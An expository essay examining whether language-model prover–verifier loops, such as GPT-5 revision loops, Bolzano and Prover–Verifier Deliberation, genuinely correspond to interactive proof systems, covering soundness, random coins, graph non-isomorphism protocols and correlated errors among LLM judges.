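# Language-Model Prover–Verifier Loops and Interactive Proof Systems: Whether the Analogy Holds

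## The two things being compared

In a prover–verifier loop, one copy of a language model writes a proof or an answer and another copy looks for mistakes in it. They go back and forth until the second copy accepts or they reach a preset number of attempts. Interactive proof systems are an older idea from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In these systems, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and a mathematical guarantee limits how often the verifier accepts a false statement. The two arrangements share a vocabulary and are superficially similar, but it is much less clear that anything known about interactive proof systems applies to prover–verifier loops.

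*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a concrete example of a prover–verifier loop. One instance of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that year, writes a proof, and another accepts it or reports its flaws. This repeats at most 15 times. Le Duc and Liberti reported solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and proofs or refutations for 20 of 66 published conjectures about cyclic numbers, which are relatives of the primes. They warn at the start of the paper that nobody should yet take any of these proofs as correct. Number theorists had by then already rejected some that Le Duc and Liberti had believed, so it matters in practice how reliable the verifier's acceptance is.

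In a remark on their protocol, Le Duc and Liberti call the loop reminiscent of interactive proofs, but for now "just an analogy rather than a correspondence". They give three reasons. First, they write that every result about interactive proofs relies on a verifier that can challenge the prover with random bits. Second, their own verifier behaves randomly, but so does their prover. Third, a loop that stops after at most N repetitions is "unlikely to be admissible in IP", the class of problems that have interactive proofs. The remark is five sentences long, and they are openly unsure about it, but each reason is specific enough to test against the definition of an interactive proof and the theorems about it. The reason about the cap on repetitions can also be tested against what happens when people let a loop run longer.

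### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent is a language model with instructions for a job and often tools it can use. In Le Duc and Liberti's system, the prover and the verifier are both GPT-5 with access to a Python interpreter, and they differ only in their prompts.

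Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce a different proof on a second run, or a different verdict on the same proof. Le Duc and Liberti list this as a practical nuisance because nobody can reproduce a run exactly. They advise saving every valid proof, since the system may never find it again. They also mean this randomness when they call their verifier probabilistic.

### Decision problems and short proofs

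Complexity theory mostly studies decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions that apply to infinitely many inputs, such as "is this whole number prime?". Theorists identify the problem with the set L of inputs for which the answer is yes, so a claim has the form "x belongs to L". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ. Theorists usually treat such an algorithm as feasible. These notions apply only to whole problems. As Le Duc and Liberti note in passing, "only problems are hard, not single instances", because for any single yes-or-no question, a trivial program can print the right answer.

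The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes answers have short proofs. If the answer for an input is yes, some string of polynomial length passes a check by a polynomial-time program; if the answer is no, no string passes. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (Babai, 1990), by László Babai, one of the two independent sources of the theory of interactive proofs, illustrates the class and its limits with a fable. King Arthur wants to seat 150 quarrelsome knights around a table so that each sits in peace with his neighbours. He gives the job to Merlin, who can compute anything but whom he does not trust. If a good seating exists, Merlin writes it down, and Arthur checks the 150 pairs of neighbours. If none exists, Merlin knows it at once but has no practical way to prove it. He could list every possible seating and point out the quarrel in each, but Arthur could not read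 the whole list within the lifetime of the universe.

Problems whose *no* answers have short proofs form the class coNP. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, no method of writing short proofs will cover every case in which Merlin needs to show that no seating exists.

### What an interactive proof is

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, began by observing that NP already has a prover and a verifier. The prover sends one string and the verifier checks it, with no further exchange. They thought this was a good account of proofs that can be written down in a book, and wanted one for proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can interrupt at a crucial point with a question. They noted that writing for the book is harder because the writer has to answer every possible question in advance. Babai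 developed a closely related system in the same year.

The definition now in use, as the textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* states it, runs as follows. Both parties receive the same input x. The verifier is an algorithm that can toss coins and whose total running time is polynomial in the length of x. The prover is any function whatever from the messages so far to a next message, so its computing power has no limit, and nothing obliges it to be honest. The two take turns sending messages. One message from the verifier and the prover's reply make up a round, and the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the length of x. At the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol is an interactive proof for L if it meets two conditions:

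- Completeness: if x belongs to L, there is a prover that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if x does not belong to L, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

In symbols, with V for the verifier, P for the prover and r for the verifier's coin tosses:

x ∈ L ⇒ ∃P: Pr over r [V accepts] ≥ 2/3

x ∉ L ⇒ ∀P: Pr over r [V accepts] ≤ 1/3

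The soundness error of a protocol is the highest probability that any prover can get a false claim accepted, so the definition allows an error of up to 1/3. That would be a poor standard for a mathematical proof, but the constants are a convention. In the 1989 journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff required errors that shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. They also noted that a verifier can get the error below 2⁻ⁿ by running the protocol many times and taking the majority result. If the soundness error is 1/3, a majority vote over 101 independent runs reduces it to less than one in a thousand.

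The textbook chapter gives an everyday example. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste. A sceptic has her turn away, tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, and asks her to taste both and say which is which. They do this 50 times. If she can taste the difference, she gets all 50 right, but if she is guessing, her chance of doing so is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. The sceptic learns nothing about how she does it and doesn't need to be able to taste the difference himself.

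The first example that Goldwasser and colleagues gave has the same structure but uses arithmetic. A number is a quadratic residue modulo m if it is the remainder that some square leaves on division by m. (All the numbers here have no factor in common with m.) For m = 7, the residues are 1, 2 and 4, and the nonresidues are 3, 5 and 6. The prover claims that x is a nonresidue. The verifier picks a random r, tosses a coin, and sends the remainder of r² on heads or of x·r² on tails. The prover then has to say how the coin fell. If x = 3, the claim is true, and the message is 1, 2 or 4 on heads and 3, 5 or 6 on tails, so a prover that can recognise residues is always right. If x = 2, the claim is false, and the message is 1, 2 or 4 either way, each equally likely. The message then gives no information about the coin toss, so even a prover with infinite computing power can only guess. The verifier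 could check the claim alone for a modulus as small as 7, but there was no known efficient way to do so for a large m whose factors nobody knows.

### Every claim, every prover, and then the coins

The definition is strong mainly because its soundness condition covers every false claim and every prover. A verifier that always accepts one false claim has a soundness error of 1, even if it rejects all the others and years of random testing could miss the exception. The condition also covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet, including those of an opponent who has studied the verifier's program and had unlimited time to look for a weakness.

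The probability comes from the verifier's coin tosses and does not depend on which claims are typical or how provers usually behave. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses. This makes the idea attractive to anyone who outsources a computation. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, gives the example of a client who rents a cloud server and wants to check the result with far less effort than redoing the work.

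The order of the quantifiers matters too. For any strategy the prover fixes before the coins are tossed, at most a third of the possible coin sequences lead to a false acceptance. If the order were reversed, the prover could choose a separate strategy for each coin sequence, as if it knew all the tosses in advance, and Marla would pass all 50 trials even with no sense of taste.

The two founding papers differed on how much the prover may learn about the verifier's coin tosses after they are made. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep its tosses secret (private coins), and both examples above depend on that secrecy. In Babai's version, the Arthur–Merlin game, the prover, Merlin, sees each toss as soon as the verifier, Arthur, makes it (public coins), but he cannot foresee the next one. The class AM contains the problems that a two-message game of this kind can decide. Arthur sends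 a random string, Merlin replies, and Arthur uses a deterministic polynomial-time check to decide whether to accept.

Babai contrasted the old kind of proof, formal proof, with a new kind that provides "overwhelming statistical evidence". NP is the class of claims with efficient formal proofs, and IP is the class of claims with efficient proofs of the new kind.

### IP = PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, with no limit on time. It contains both NP and coNP. In December 1989 complexity theorists found that IP = PSPACE, meaning that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof and no problem outside it does.

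Hardly anyone had expected this. Interaction with a verifier that tosses no coins can prove only statements in NP, as the chapter *Interactive proofs* explains, and theorists tend to think that randomness by itself adds little to what a computer can do efficiently. There was no strong reason to suppose that the two together would do much better. Babai had seen IP as a slight extension of NP and thought it plausible that it did not even include coNP, which would have left Merlin with no way to prove that a seating does not exist. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had added formal evidence for this view by constructing an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that all parties may consult, relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. After that, Babai wrote, "it took considerable courage for anyone to even try" to find an interactive proof for a problem as hard as the permanent,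 which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs and is far harder to compute.

On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail a way to verify the permanent with several provers who cannot talk to one another. On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced that one prover is enough. Their result put all of coNP inside IP, and on 26 December Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE. The oracle result was correct, but it didn't settle what is possible without an oracle, because the new protocols use a problem's internal algebra in a way that fails when an arbitrary oracle is added. In the fable, Merlin reads the 13 December message in the cave where he is imprisoned and writes to Arthur the same day. He asks the king to have his dice ready and offers to prove, with a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of error, that the knights have no peaceful seating.

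## How the loops work and which part matches which

### Revision loops

Le Duc and Liberti start from a theorem statement T in ordinary mathematical prose. At iteration i, the prover writes a complete proof Pᵢ. The verifier reads T and Pᵢ and answers YES or NO. If the answer is NO, it also gives the position pᵢ of the flaw and evidence Eᵢ that something is wrong there. The next prover receives T, Pᵢ, pᵢ and Eᵢ. It is told to find the core idea of the old proof and repair it with as few changes as possible, or to write a new proof if that fails. The loop stops at the first YES or after 15 iterations. The five Olympiad proofs took between three and nine iterations, and one of the conjectures about cyclic numbers took all 15. After a YES, a human and the proof checker Lean must still accept a formal version of the proof.

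The verifier is two instances of GPT-5 that read the proof one after the other with slightly different prompts, which makes it more likely that one of them finds a fault. Le Duc and Liberti wanted to run more provers and verifiers in parallel but could not afford to. They instruct the verifier to explain every logical flaw it finds, to suggest no fixes, and to mark as wrong any proof that appeals to the state of the literature.

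The system uses each agent once and then discards it. A GPT-5 instance has a context window of 400,000 tokens, and one kept for the whole loop would soon fill it and make more mistakes. Le Duc and Liberti also suspect that a prover is less likely to explore new ideas if it is shown its own failed attempts. So each new prover receives only the latest proof and the latest criticisms of it, and each new verifier receives only the theorem and the proof to judge.

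Bolzano, an open-source system built mainly at Charles University in Prague, has more parts and a longer memory. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes several provers that work on the same problem in parallel without seeing one another's current work. They may write proofs, look for counterexamples or settle special cases. A verifier then reads all their work, identifies unjustified steps, combines compatible ideas and decides what to keep. It updates three shared documents, which hold working notes, detailed proofs and a statement of the current outcome for the human researcher. A summariser writes a short account of the iteration, and the next iteration starts from the updated documents.

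Bolzano runs for a preset number of iterations, regardless of any verdict, and then marks the run "completed" whether or not it has solved the problem. Zámečník and colleagues set the number to two or four in experiments on about 3,800 open problems, and estimate that Bolzano solved about 200 of them. A researcher can also intervene between iterations. *Bolzano*, an earlier paper by the same team (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from complexity theory. After four iterations had produced a flawed proof, an expert told the system to drop its case analysis and try a different strategy, and four more iterations produced a proof with no significant gaps.

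Bolzano's verifier edits the mathematics it judges. The revision loop in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) prevents this. Its reviewer receives a read-only copy of the candidate solution, so it can't edit a proof and then approve its own edit. It also doesn't see the prover's private reasoning. The reviewer compares each version with the original problem and sends its findings back, until it accepts one or the run reaches its resource limit.

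### A challenge loop

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, designed a loop in which the verifier asks questions. They call it Prover–Verifier Deliberation and use it on difficult multiple-choice questions. The prover picks an answer and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that someone could check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier then has three options:

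- ACCEPT, if every sub-claim is specific and checkable and they are all consistent with one another.
- REJECT, if it finds a clear error or contradiction.
- CHALLENGE, if it wants a better justification. It picks the single most doubtful sub-claim and asks a question about it. The prover replies and may change its answer, and the verifier then chooses again.

If the verifier has not accepted by its T-th turn, the attempt ends in rejection. T was 12 in most experiments. The protocol can also allow up to K attempts, giving the prover a summary of how the earlier ones failed. If none succeeds, a majority vote over their final answers decides the result.

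Sedoc and colleagues focus on the outcome "Accept + No Change", in which the verifier accepts and the prover keeps its original answer throughout. If the prover changed its answer before the verifier accepted, they treat the change as a sign of uncertainty and do not count the answer as confident. A system can report the "Accept + No Change" answers with confidence and withhold the others or pass them to a stronger model or a human.

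One of their examples concerns a test kit for an outbreak of a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the option of sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's RNA and then developing a real-time PCR test. One of its five sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before anyone can sequence it. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The prover admitted this but said that copying is still the standard, validated method for diagnostic kits. The verifier accepted this reply, and the prover's answer, which was correct, counted as accepted without change.

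In the standard version, the verifier can accept on its first turn without asking anything, in which case the exchange is one written argument and one reading of it. A stricter version requires the verifier to challenge the prover at least once before accepting. With Sonnet as the prover and Haiku as the verifier, exchanges averaged 1.7 rounds under the standard instructions and 3.0 under the stricter ones.

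### The parts side by side

The table compares an interactive proof with the revision loop of Le Duc and Liberti and with Prover–Verifier Deliberation as the challenge loop.

| Part | Interactive proof | Revision loop | Challenge loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "x belongs to L", fixed throughout | "T is a theorem", fixed throughout | "This answer is right"; the answer may change |
| Prover | Any function from the messages so far to the next message, with no limit on computing power | A new GPT-5 instance for each version of the proof | One language model that remembers the exchange |
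| Verifier | A polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins | Two new GPT-5 instances for each version | A second language model that remembers the exchange |
| Verifier's messages | Questions, computed from the input, the coins and earlier replies | The place and nature of each flaw | A question about one sub-claim |
| Prover's messages | Answers to the questions | A complete new proof | A better justification, sometimes with a new answer |
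| Randomness | The verifier's coin tosses, which the error bound depends on | Random choice of tokens by both models | Random choice of tokens by both models |
| Stopping rule | At most a polynomial number of rounds | First YES, or 15 iterations | ACCEPT, REJECT, or the verifier's T-th turn |
| Verdict | Accept or reject, with a proven limit on error | A proof that the verifier accepted, or nothing | An answer, marked as accepted without change or not |

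Every part of a language-model prover–verifier loop has a counterpart in an interactive proof system. The provers are the easiest to match. The definition of an interactive proof allows any prover, so a language model qualifies however unreliable it is. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely on this in their benchmark Merlin-Bench, described in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. They use language-model agents as provers and an ordinary program as the verifier, and they choose protocols whose soundness error is at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, whichever model is the prover.

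The verifiers match less well. In an interactive proof, the verifier is an algorithm simple enough that people can prove how it behaves against every possible prover. In both loops, the verifier is a neural network, and people know how it behaves mainly from testing it.

Bolzano's parallel provers resemble those in the multi-prover proofs that Nisan used for the permanent in 1989, but Bolzano's verifier has no procedure for using one prover's answer to expose another's as false. In those proofs, the verifier can do this by questioning the provers separately. Bolzano's provers also work separately, but only until the end of the iteration, when the verifier combines their best ideas in documents that all of them then read.

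### Searching for a proof and testing a claim

In a revision loop, the verifier's messages help the prover find a proof. Even when the verifier may not suggest fixes, as in Le Duc and Liberti's loop, telling the prover where its argument failed makes it much easier to choose what to try next. Other systems give more help. In *Albilich* (2026), a system for mathematical research, the verifier responds to an incomplete argument with a precise "proof debt" that the researcher agent still has to resolve. Bolzano's verifier, as Balko and colleagues describe it, goes further and combines the provers' ideas into solutions itself, so it also does part of the provers' work.

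The verifier's questions in an interactive proof do not help the prover in this way. In the protocol for quadratic nonresidues, the verifier sends the remainder of either r² or x·r², and the prover has to say which it was. This tests the prover, because one with a false claim cannot answer reliably, but nothing in the message could help it fix a bad argument. Advice would also be useless to the all-powerful provers that the soundness condition covers, since they can already work out which flaws the verifier is likely to notice.

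A rejection also means different things in the two systems. In a revision loop, a NO means the verifier has found fault with one proof. The theorem may still be true, and even 15 rejected proofs don't settle whether it is. In an interactive proof, the verifier rejects the claim itself. It would rarely reject a true claim from an honest and capable prover, so a rejection is evidence against either the claim or the prover.

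*Magenta* (2026) treats the loop explicitly as a search. It describes a system that couples a language model to Lean, and it borrows a measure from learning theory: the number of mistakes M(q), meaning rejected answers, that the system makes before it finds a verified answer to a question q. Suppose that A(q) is the set of possible answers and that the feedback after each rejection rules out half of those still left. Then

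M(q) ≤ log₂ |A(q)|

If feedback on each mistake halved the remaining answers, a system with a million possible answers would make fewer than 20 mistakes. The halving is only an illustration, and the argument fails if the model keeps returning to answers the verifier has already rejected. But it explains why feedback is so valuable in a search. Without feedback, the system might have to try the million answers one by one. The definition of an interactive proof has no such measure because the prover may take any amount of time to find its replies. The bound on M(q) also does not show how often a verifier accepts a wrong answer.

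The conversation also plays a different part. In the loop of Le Duc and Liberti, the verifier that finally outputs YES has received only the theorem and the last version of the proof. Someone could check that proof just as well years later without any record of the exchange. In the terms Goldwasser and colleagues used in 1985, the loop is a way of writing a proof for a book. The interaction helps the prover write the proof, but the verifier's decision does not depend on the interaction. Marla's evidence, by contrast, is that she answered unpredictable questions correctly, so a list of her 50 answers proves nothing to someone who doubts that the sceptic tossed his coins fairly.

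Prover–Verifier Deliberation is closer to a test, because its verifier asks questions to check an answer and judges the replies as well as the original argument. Sedoc and colleagues wanted to know which answers to trust, which is also the purpose of an interactive proof. They state that they did not design the method to raise the share of correct answers. However, the method gives no reason why a prover with a wrong answer should be unable to reply convincingly. A fluent model may well be able to defend a false sub-claim, whereas no prover can do better than chance at guessing a fair coin toss it cannot see.

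### When the claim changes

An interactive proof concerns a single claim throughout. In the formal model of Goldwasser and colleagues, both parties read the input from a shared tape that neither can write on. The claim must stay the same for the evidence to add up. If Marla passed 30 trials with Coke and Pepsi, then claimed instead that she could tell Coke from lemonade, the sceptic would have to start counting again.

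Prover–Verifier Deliberation allows the prover to switch claims partway through. If it changes its answer from B to D after two challenges, its earlier replies defended a different claim from the one it now makes. "Accept + No Change" removes most of this difficulty. If an attempt succeeds only when the answer stays the same, it tests one fixed claim, that the prover's first answer is correct, and any change counts as a rejection. But only the letter of the answer has to stay the same, so the supporting argument can still change. In the retrovirus example, the prover replaced the sub-claim that copying RNA into DNA was necessary with the weaker one that it was standard practice. That was a reasonable correction, but it meant that the verifier accepted a different argument from the one the prover first gave.

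Later that year, the same three researchers described a stricter protocol in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), in which a person questions a language model about a fixed claim. In one example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks particular speakers and rooms against fixed records. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim once the total crosses a preset threshold, but rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but add no evidence. The researchers prove that this protocol meets the standard definition of an interactive proof if the verifier runs in polynomial time and the limits on the two kinds of error are far enough apart. Using this result requires a known limit on how often each check would pass a false claim. Prover–Verifier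 Deliberation has no such limit, because its verifier simply decides whether a reply is good enough.

Every agent in a revision loop receives the same theorem statement, but the resulting proof can still establish something different. Two of Le Duc and Liberti's cyclic-number proofs, for conjectures 6 and 32, cover only sufficiently large numbers and give no explicit bound, which leaves the full conjectures open. Zámečník and colleagues found proofs of weaker versions of the original questions among Bolzano's failures. Partly for this reason, the reviewer in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* compares each candidate with the original problem. Such changes are easy to miss in prose, because a proof can begin with the right statement and add an assumption halfway through without flagging it.

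The loop can also end by disproving the claim it started from. Three of the 20 results on cyclic numbers were refutations, and Le Duc and Liberti use a separate agent, the refiner, that can recognise a disproof and replace T with its negation. In an interactive proof for L, the prover only has to convince the verifier that x is in L when it is. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the prover does not have to show that x is not in L when it isn't. Settling a question either way requires one protocol for the claim and another for its negation.

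### A revision loop written as a protocol

Despite these differences, a revision loop can have the outward form of an interactive proof. Goldwasser and colleagues first defined an interactive protocol, which covers only the form of the exchange and lets both machines toss coins. They then added the completeness and soundness conditions to define an interactive proof system. Recent work keeps this distinction between protocol and proof. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes an interactive proof as a protocol that satisfies the two conditions, and Shu and colleagues treat a protocol as just a number of messages, a format for them and an order of speaking.

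Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook that also contains the story of Marla, write each message as a function of the input and the messages before it. The loop of Le Duc and Liberti fits this pattern. Let g be the prover, f the verifier and rᵢ the random numbers that the verifier uses to choose its tokens. Then

P₁ = g(T)

(verdictᵢ, pᵢ, Eᵢ) = f(T, Pᵢ, rᵢ)

Pᵢ₊₁ = g(T, Pᵢ, pᵢ, Eᵢ)

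The verifier accepts at the first YES and rejects if P₁₅ also gets a NO. The system discards its agents, but it still fits the form of an interactive proof because a function can ignore earlier messages. The two GPT-5 instances that read each proof jointly make up f. The prover's random choices also fit, since both machines may toss coins.

The operator can keep the verifier's total work below a fixed limit by capping the length of each verdict and the running time of the verifier's Python code. But a protocol has to handle inputs of every length, and GPT-5 can read only 400,000 tokens, so strictly speaking the protocol needs a hypothetical version of the model whose capacity grows with the input. Bolzano would also need a final decision to accept or reject, because it currently stops when its iterations run out. Zámečník and colleagues regard everything in Bolzano's documents as unproven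 until a human or a formal system has checked it.

Even a verifier that always outputs YES gives an interactive protocol, with a soundness error of 1. To show that the loop is an interactive proof, one would first have to define L. A natural choice is the set of statements that have a correct proof of at most a certain length. One would then have to show that for every statement outside L, no sequence of texts, even one written to produce a false YES, makes GPT-5 output YES with probability above 1/3. Le Duc and Liberti do not attempt this, and Sedoc and colleagues write that the formal guarantees do not carry over to their own loop.

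Even such a result would not give mathematicians everything they want from the loop, because soundness concerns only false statements. A verifier could be sound and still accept a wrong proof of a true theorem, which a mathematician could not publish. Le Duc and Liberti judged at least two of the arguments that their verifier had accepted, on conjectures 14 and 35, to be wrong. These are not necessarily failures of soundness, since a wrong argument can have a true conclusion.

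## The verifier's randomness: unpredictable questions and sampled verdicts

Le Duc and Liberti contrast their loop with interactive proofs, in which the verifier can use random bits to challenge the prover, but they also call their own verifier "actually probabilistic". Whether it has the kind of randomness an interactive proof needs depends on what the random bits do in such a proof, which a problem about graphs illustrates well.

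### Telling two graphs apart

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. Writing down such a renaming gives a short proof that the graphs are isomorphic. Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder, because there are too many renamings for a short proof to go through them all. A graph with n vertices has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them, which is already more than two billion billion for 20 vertices. Shu and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether non-isomorphism always has some other kind of short proof.

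An interactive proof gets around this. The prover claims that the graphs G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, renames its vertices at random, sends the prover the result and asks which graph it came from.

Suppose G₀ is a hexagon and G₁ is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six vertices, each with two neighbours. The claim is true, and the prover can tell which graph the verifier shuffled by checking whether it is in one piece or two. If G₀ and G₁ are instead both hexagons, with the same six vertex names in a different order, the claim is false. There are 60 ways to arrange six names around a hexagon, and the verifier's message is equally likely to be any of them, whichever graph it picked. The message therefore gives no information about the coin toss, and any prover is right with probability exactly 1/2.

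The two parties then repeat the test with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each time. A prover with a false claim has a (1/2)¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, chance of answering correctly in all 15 repetitions. A prover that can tell the graphs apart always answers correctly. The verifier, like the sceptic with Marla's cups, doesn't need to be able to tell them apart.

Shu and colleagues include this protocol in Merlin-Bench, their benchmark for language-model agents. Their verifier sends 24 shuffled graphs at once and accepts only if all 24 answers are right, so it accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. Seeing all the graphs together does not help a prover with a false claim, because every sequence of 24 coin tosses is equally likely given those graphs.

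In the simplest of the seven cases, one graph is a ladder with its ends joined, and the other is the same ladder joined with a half twist. Each has between 1,402 and 2,002 vertices, and every vertex has three neighbours. The lengths are chosen so that only the twisted ladder can be coloured with two colours without an edge joining two vertices of the same colour. An agent that notices this can answer with a few lines of code. In the largest case, each graph has 10,800 vertices, and finding the difference means recovering a single bit that the construction hides. Many agents may fail at that, but the only consequence is that a true claim is not accepted.

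### Private and public coins

This protocol needs private coins. A prover that could see each toss would always name the right graph, and the verifier would accept any claim it made. Secrecy takes some care when the prover is an agent that can run code on the same computer as the verifier. Shu and colleagues run the verifier as a separate service, keep its private data out of the agent's workspace and instruct the agent not to look elsewhere.

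Other protocols work even if the prover sees the coins. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for matrix multiplication. The prover claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The verifier draws a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong in even one entry, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2.

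To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose its entry in row j and column k, D_jk, is not zero. Fix every coordinate of t except the k-th. Changing the k-th coordinate from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of Dt by D_jk, so at least one of these two equally likely values makes that entry nonzero and reveals the error.

The prover may see t because it has already committed to C. If it saw t beforehand, it could choose a wrong C whose errors cancel for that vector. The coins have to be unpredictable when the prover makes the commitment they test, but they don't always have to stay secret afterwards.

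Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that any private-coin protocol can be turned into a public-coin protocol for the same problem, with at most two more rounds. This was surprising because the graph protocol seems to depend entirely on keeping the verifier's coin flips secret.

The public version of the graph protocol replaces the question about the coin with a question about the size of a set, which contains every relabelled copy of either graph. Suppose for simplicity that neither graph has any symmetry, so that each has n! different copies. If the graphs are isomorphic, they have the same copies, and the set has size n!. If they are not, they have no copies in common, and the set has size 2·n!. The prover has to give evidence that the set has the larger size.

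The verifier openly draws a random hash function, which gives every graph one of 4·n! codes. It then openly draws one of the codes and asks the prover for a graph in the collection with that code, together with the renaming that shows the graph belongs there. If the collection has n! graphs, a graph with that code exists with probability at most 1/4. If it has 2·n! graphs, the probability is at least 3/8. The verifier repeats this many times and accepts if the prover succeeds in more than, say, 5/16 of the attempts. Graphs with symmetries require a small change to what the verifier counts.

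Replacing private coins with public ones mainly adds work for the prover. With private coins, it compares each shuffled graph with two graphs it already knows, but with public coins it has to search an enormous collection for a graph that has the right code. Arnon and Rothblum (2021) point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* that the general transformation makes the honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial in its original running time. The definition gives the prover unlimited computing power, but a language model doesn't have that, so private coins can still be the practical choice.

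### What a sampled verdict lacks

The argument that the graph protocol is sound has four premises:

- Known distribution: the coin is fair, and every renaming is equally likely.
- Independence: the coins do not depend on the claim or on anything the prover does.
- Freshness: each repetition uses new coins.
- Detection: there is a proof that, if the claim is false, at least a known share of the possible coin tosses lead to rejection, whatever the prover does. Here the share is one half.

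The random numbers used to sample a language model's verdict can meet the premises of known distribution, independence and freshness. The software draws a new random number to choose each token, and the prover's text doesn't affect the draw. Le Duc and Liberti's verifier would count as probabilistic if the term only required good random numbers.

The detection premise fails. Suppose the model reads a flawed proof and gives YES a probability of 0.98. A sampled verdict will then wrongly accept the proof 98% of the time. That probability depends on how the network reads the prover's text, so a more persuasive text might raise it to 0.999. For another flawed proof it might be 0.01, and nobody has proved an upper limit that holds for all flawed proofs. In the graph protocol, by contrast, the prover cannot change the probability of 1/2, because it follows from how the verifier shuffles the graphs.

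Removing the verifier's randomness would make the graph protocol unsound but would barely change how well a language model judges proofs. If the verifier in the graph protocol always picked G₀, the prover would answer "G₀" every time and get every false claim accepted. If an operator makes a language model always choose its most likely token, its verdicts vary much less from run to run, and it may become a slightly better or worse judge, but it still judges proofs in the same way. Soundness does not require randomness in general, since a proof checker such as Lean uses none.

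Le Duc and Liberti describe the difference as one of challenging the prover, which is slightly inaccurate. The verifier in Freivalds' test can check a finished matrix without asking the prover anything. A revision loop whose verifier only reads finished proofs could therefore also use randomness in the relevant sense, but it would need a random test of the proof with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

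Conversely, asking questions is not enough if the prover can predict them. In Prover–Verifier Deliberation, the verifier's wording varies because it samples its tokens, but Sedoc and colleagues instruct it to challenge the most doubtful sub-claim, which a capable prover can often predict and prepare for.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Repeating the graph protocol makes its error tiny. Asking a language model for its verdict several times could reduce error in the same way, depending on how the errors are spread across the flawed proofs.

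Suppose a verifier accepts 20 of 100 flawed proofs on an average reading. If each proof has a 20% chance of acceptance on every reading, and the operator requires five YES verdicts in a row, the false-accept rate falls to 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But the average would also be 20 if the model accepted ten of the proofs every time and each of the other 90 with probability 1/9. Five readings would then catch nearly all of the 90 but none of the ten, and the false-accept rate would stay at about 10% however many more readings the operator added. In both cases the model uses new random numbers for each reading, but the weights that lead it to accept those ten proofs don't change.

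The available measurements look more like the second case. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model scores attempts at a task, and the score can be an average of K separate evaluations. Averaging divides the score's variance by K but leaves its bias unchanged. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. The early gains came from averaging out noise, and the later ones were small because the evaluations tended to be wrong in the same direction on harder examples.

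Using different models helps less than their number suggests. A common way to measure this is the effective number of independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine language-model judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on these items, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

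*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar figure: ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. It also compares two judges built on the same Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used in training, which is closer to asking one model repeatedly. Their errors had correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two readings by GPT-5 have even more in common, since they use the same weights. The judges in these experiments compared chat responses or classified texts, so the numbers may differ for mathematical proofs. Still, there is little reason to expect judges to make independent errors on a subtle gap in a proof when they do not on simpler judgments.

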